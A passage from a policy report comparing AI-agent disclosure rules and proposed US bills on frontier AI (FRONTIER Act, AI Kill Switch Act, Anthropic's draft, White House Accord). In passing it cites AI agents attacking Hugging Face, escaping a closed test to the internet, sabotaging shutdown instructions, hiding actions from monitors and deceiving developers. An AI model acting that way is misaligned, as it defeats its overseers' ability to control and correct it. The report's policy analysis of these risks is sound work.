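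- Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer checks a sample of its recorded reasoning every two weeks.
- For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes, are off limits to the agent.

This is an internal audit reported by Dayos itself, so it is weaker evidence than an independent audit. But a customer who received the list would know a good deal about what the agent may do.

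Users should at least know what actions the agent can take, what data it can access and what they themselves are responsible for. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that companies should tell people when they are dealing with an agent and give them a way to reach a human. The complaints agent could do most of this in three sentences: "I am an AI agent. I can see your orders and refund up to €200. Type 'person' to speak to our staff."

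### The United Kingdom

British law has no counterpart to the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models or to California's frontier AI framework. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, published a paper on agents in March 2026. The four regulators agreed that existing rules cover most agents, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

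The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has given the most specific advice on disclosure. In guidance from the same month, it tells traders to inform consumers that they are dealing with an AI agent if this might affect their decisions about a transaction. Traders must not exaggerate what the agent can do. People should regularly review how the agent handles matters such as prices, refunds and complaints, and the trader should correct problems quickly.

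For example, a customer who thinks an employee has examined the photograph of a broken chair might accept a repair instead of insisting on a refund. In that case, the furniture retailer should disclose that it is using an AI agent. This duty falls on the retailer as the trader, unlike the duty to give notice under EU rules.

Companies must follow the consumer law behind the guidance, although the guidance itself is not law. The CMA can fine a company that breaks this law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, whether an employee or an AI agent misled the customer.

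The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has also consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions. The guidance would be relevant to an agent that ranks job applicants, though it is not specific to agents. Reed Smith stresses that a company remains accountable for a system even if it bought it from someone else.

In the government's latest proposal, on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that the principles should come before a British AI bill. Developers would therefore have no new duties until governments had agreed on the principles and put them into national law.

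### Binding rules and guidance for agents

| Country | Binding disclosure | Who receives it | Official text on agents | Force of that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Filing, security assessments, labels | Authorities, people who see the content | Guidelines of May 2026, Framework 3.0 | Guidance that regulators may use as a yardstick |
| South Korea | Notices, labels, explanations, results of safety work | Users, the ministry | No national scheme | None |
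| Singapore | No general AI law | Nobody under such a law | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | What consumer and data protection law requires | Customers, people whose data a company uses | CMA guidance, regulators' joint paper | Guidance on binding law |

South Korea's law covers AI agents without naming them, but it would require the same notice for an agent that only answers questions as for one that can spend a customer's money. Singapore's framework would give the customer more useful information, though a retailer can ignore it without breaking any AI law. The companies most willing to follow it may be those that already keep good logs.

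Guidance can still gain some force if a buyer writes Singapore's recommendations into a contract or a Chinese regulator measures a company against Framework 3.0. In Britain, the CMA's advice has more force where it applies, because it explains a law that carries large fines. But that law requires fair treatment of consumers and doesn't give customers a general right to know an agent's permissions.

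South Korea may be able to close part of the gap without a new statute. According to OhmyNews, the ministry aims to revise its guidelines on high-impact AI by January 2027. It could use them to recommend that companies explain which actions an agent can take without approval, as well as how it reached a result.

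## What would the proposed US rules change?

Congress has not passed any of the AI transparency bills before it. The most detailed one, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report some incidents that harm nobody, and would have outside experts judge the largest companies' safety measures. It would also stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing most of their frontier AI laws. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. None of these proposals clearly covers a software firm that builds an agent on someone else's model.

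### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Much of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows the state laws. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report on each new model, and large ones would also need a frontier AI framework. The computing threshold is again 10^26 operations. But the bill measures a company's size over three years, and counts spending as well as revenue:

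- A large frontier developer took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large one took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

A start-up with $200 million in revenue has only the basic duties under the state laws, but the bill would require it to have a framework and a yearly audit if it had also spent $1 billion on AI. A research company with no sales would still be exempt from these requirements, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions to count as large.

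A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. This could be a big change from SB 53, which only lists topics and lets each company decide what to promise. For example, the Under Secretary might require every developer to state how many failed shutdowns in testing would block a release.

The bill might also cover changes to an agent's tools. Under SB 53, a developer that connects an existing model to its users' bank accounts may not have to publish a new report. The bill treats a new feature as a substantial modification if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The effect on agents would depend largely on the criteria, which the Under Secretary would write.

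### Near misses and internal models

The bill keeps most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement that unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model cause injury. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

The bill would therefore require a company to report the theft of its model's weights even if nobody has been hurt, which no state does. The company would also find it hard to argue that it didn't have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent that reached the internet from a closed test and returned without touching anything.

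CNA describes a separate federal bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Requiring companies to report attempts would catch more near misses than the FRONTIER Act, but it could send officials more reports than they can handle.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of their risk assessments for internal use every three months, or on another schedule the department accepts. Like the states, it sets no minimum content for the summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants more detail on one kind of internal use, and its October framework would have companies disclose AI's role in developing new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use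 AI*).

### Who would judge the safety measures?

Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their safety measures are adequate.

If a model stayed just below its developer's threshold for hacking ability, an auditor could confirm only that the company had kept its promises. A verification organisation could object that the threshold was too high or that the tests could not reveal a dangerous model. The organisation would also assess internal use, and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

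The organisation would also have a reason to be strict. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

The bill's standard is less strict. Safety measures are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a developer expects its model to produce $100 billion in benefits, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster costing $20 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. An assessor might give more weight to deaths or doubt the company's forecast, but the bill does not specify how to compare the benefits with the risk.

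### What pre-emption would do to state duties

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as targets. A state could argue that duties it enacted before the federal law are not "new", but the summary makes clear that the sponsors intend to override these three laws.

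State frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and the Illinois audits would all go. Other state rules would survive:

- Laws on how businesses use AI, such as California's rule that large companies may not present a customer service chatbot as human, would remain.
- California's law on training data, AB 2013, would probably remain too, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.
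- General laws would still apply to developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue.

The bill's timing is a weakness because pre-emption has no delayed start date, while several federal duties do. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the states would apparently have to stop enforcing their laws that day. Large developers would have until March 2028 to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have until late August 2027 to open its channel for incident reports. A developer whose agent escaped might therefore have no frontier AI regulator to notify for almost six months.

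Supporters want to avoid fifty different sets of rules, an argument Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters makes in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The argument is reasonable, but the three existing laws are so similar that they burden companies less than it suggests. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article, says states would keep a role because their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and take companies to court. Under the bill, they could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a report 30 days late could cost a company $30 million.

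Allies of both parties oppose pre-emption. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter" in response to an earlier discussion draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act's rules on incidents would be stronger than the state laws they replaced, but a state that later found a gap, for instance in the definition of "loss of control", could not close it.

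### Bills enforced by the Federal Trade Commission

Four senators introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act on 24 September 2026: Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). According to *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, a report from the Delaware radio station WGMD, the bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse or dangerous operation. Companies would have to update this information for each new model or substantial change, and the FTC would enforce the requirement.

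A duty to disclose what a model collects would come closer to telling the furniture retailer's customer what they want to know, because it could cover the order history and web pages that an agent reads while working. The EU's training summary mostly leaves these out. But the duty probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model, and it's unclear whether the bill applies to a software firm that didn't train the model.

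In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Sen. Katie Britt, the same four senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". Nutrition labels are useful because every manufacturer lists the same nutrients in the same units. System cards have no common format, and the FTC would have to create one for them to work like nutrition labels.

In the House, H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the FTC itself write disclosure rules. Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs sponsor the bill, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Developers would document their models' training data, computing power, intended purposes, and precautions on subjects such as health care and hiring. The House bill would exempt fully open-source models, which the Senate bill covers.

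A third bill, S. 4915, would give the United States a federal counterpart to part of the EU's Article 50. Schatz introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) in June with John Curtis and Mark Warner, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It would require labels on AI-generated content and disclosure when people are interacting with a chatbot, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026). The definition of "chatbot" would matter for AI agents, because a hotel receptionist who receives an email from a guest's agent is not obviously using a chatbot.

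### The duty of care and the power to stop a model

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another approach in September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft that would give developers a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

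A duty of care would make disclosure more flexible. A company would have to answer officials' questions, such as why some of its internal agents ran unmonitored, instead of filling in a fixed list. But the answers would go to the commerce secretary, and the retailer might not see them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the draft would also override state AI laws.

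Three proposals would let the government stop a model, by different routes:

- Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and apart from constitutional claims, a court could review it only after a final order.
- Under the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers that include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors, as well as unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
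- Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first.

If an agent were spreading through other companies' systems, the first two routes would probably be faster. The third would better protect a company from an official who was mistaken or politically motivated. All three depend on disclosure, because nobody can order a company to stop an escaped model if the company has kept the escape secret.

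### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The policy framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The spending threshold would bring in research companies with no sales, which both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act exempt from their heavier duties.

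Outside evaluators would regularly review each company and its models, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to get a licence and have their methods approved. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as payment did not affect their independence, according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware.

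The draft would let a judge halt a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. Baker Botts observes that no recently disclosed incident caused harm on that scale. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would be rewriting it.

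Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see how it uses unreleased models in more detail than any quarterly summary could provide. But the essay is an outline, and neither it nor the company's draft binds anyone, including Anthropic.

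### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) calls it voluntary and describes measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

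These dates are much sooner than the first Illinois audits, in 2028, but a company that missed them would be breaking a promise rather than an AI law. The public would also learn what an auditor found only if someone published the findings. The FTC might act against a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor, since that could deceive consumers, but it would struggle to punish a company for choosing an easy audit.

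Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, have asked AI companies to negotiate another voluntary agreement, this one on the pace of development, with third parties checking compliance. They told the companies that the agreement should not replace government action, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

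### Attempts to strengthen California's law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the law to set stronger cybersecurity rules and require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. Monitoring would help companies notice escapes, but without a lower reporting threshold, they would not have to report near misses.

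In September, Governor Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). These rules are useful preparation, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor.

The California State Assembly's privacy and cybersecurity committees discussed agents at a joint hearing on 10 August. Their background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes agents that make plans, use tools and execute code, but proposes no new duty for the firms that build them. Its summary of SB 53 mentions incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but omits deception of the developer, the only category of incident that might have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

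### Which gaps would the proposals close?

| Proposal | Legal force | Near misses | Unreleased models | Agent builders | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Binding if passed | Stolen weights, loss of control | Summaries and outside assessments | No | Yes |
| Bill on evading oversight | Binding if passed | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Systems Transparency Act | Binding if passed | No | Probably not | Unclear | FTC enforcement |
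| Duty of care | Binding if passed | If officials ask | Unclear | Unclear | Government auditors |
| Anthropic's draft | None yet | Unclear | Partly, through evaluators | No | Yes |
| Amodei's outline | None | Unclear | Evaluators inside laboratories | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | None yet | Monitoring, perhaps not reporting | Yes | No | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Unclear | Unclear | No | Outside auditors |

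The proposed rules cover agent builders least because most of the proposals concern companies that train models. The FRONTIER Act would still let states regulate how businesses use AI, provided that they impose no duties on model development. A state could probably require the furniture retailer to publish its agent's €200 refund limit and list the steps that need human approval.

### Prospects in the new Congress

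Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and widen incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

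President Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, assuming every member voted. Democrats will have about 259 and 56, so they would need around 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

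### Is transparency the right main tool?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in October that mandatory transparency is the right starting point. There is a good case for this, because officials can require a company to publish its test results before they know what a safe result would be, and the results may help them find out. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation expects disclosure to start a "race to the top" on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The evidence for this is poor so far, since average scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell sharply in 2025.

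In their September letter to the Senate, MacKenzie's own organisation and its allies wrote that transparency would keep falling short unless the federal government, instead of the companies, set binding standards. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a developer from using its internal agents, even if the developer tells the state that they have twice disabled their monitoring and that it will keep using them.

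That objection supports adding powers to a disclosure law rather than replacing it. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would need a factual basis, which incident reports could provide. Bailey's position and the critics' are compatible if transparency is a first step, but less so if Congress overrides the state laws and then adds nothing for years.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's monitoring proposal could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for newcomers. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often cannot afford such costs.

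The concern about newcomers is weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because its heavier duties would apply only to companies that spend $1 billion in three years. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill targets only a handful of companies. But large companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak, particularly if those rules replace stronger state laws. The clause overriding state law in Anthropic's draft is therefore a better reason for suspicion than the draft's safety duties.
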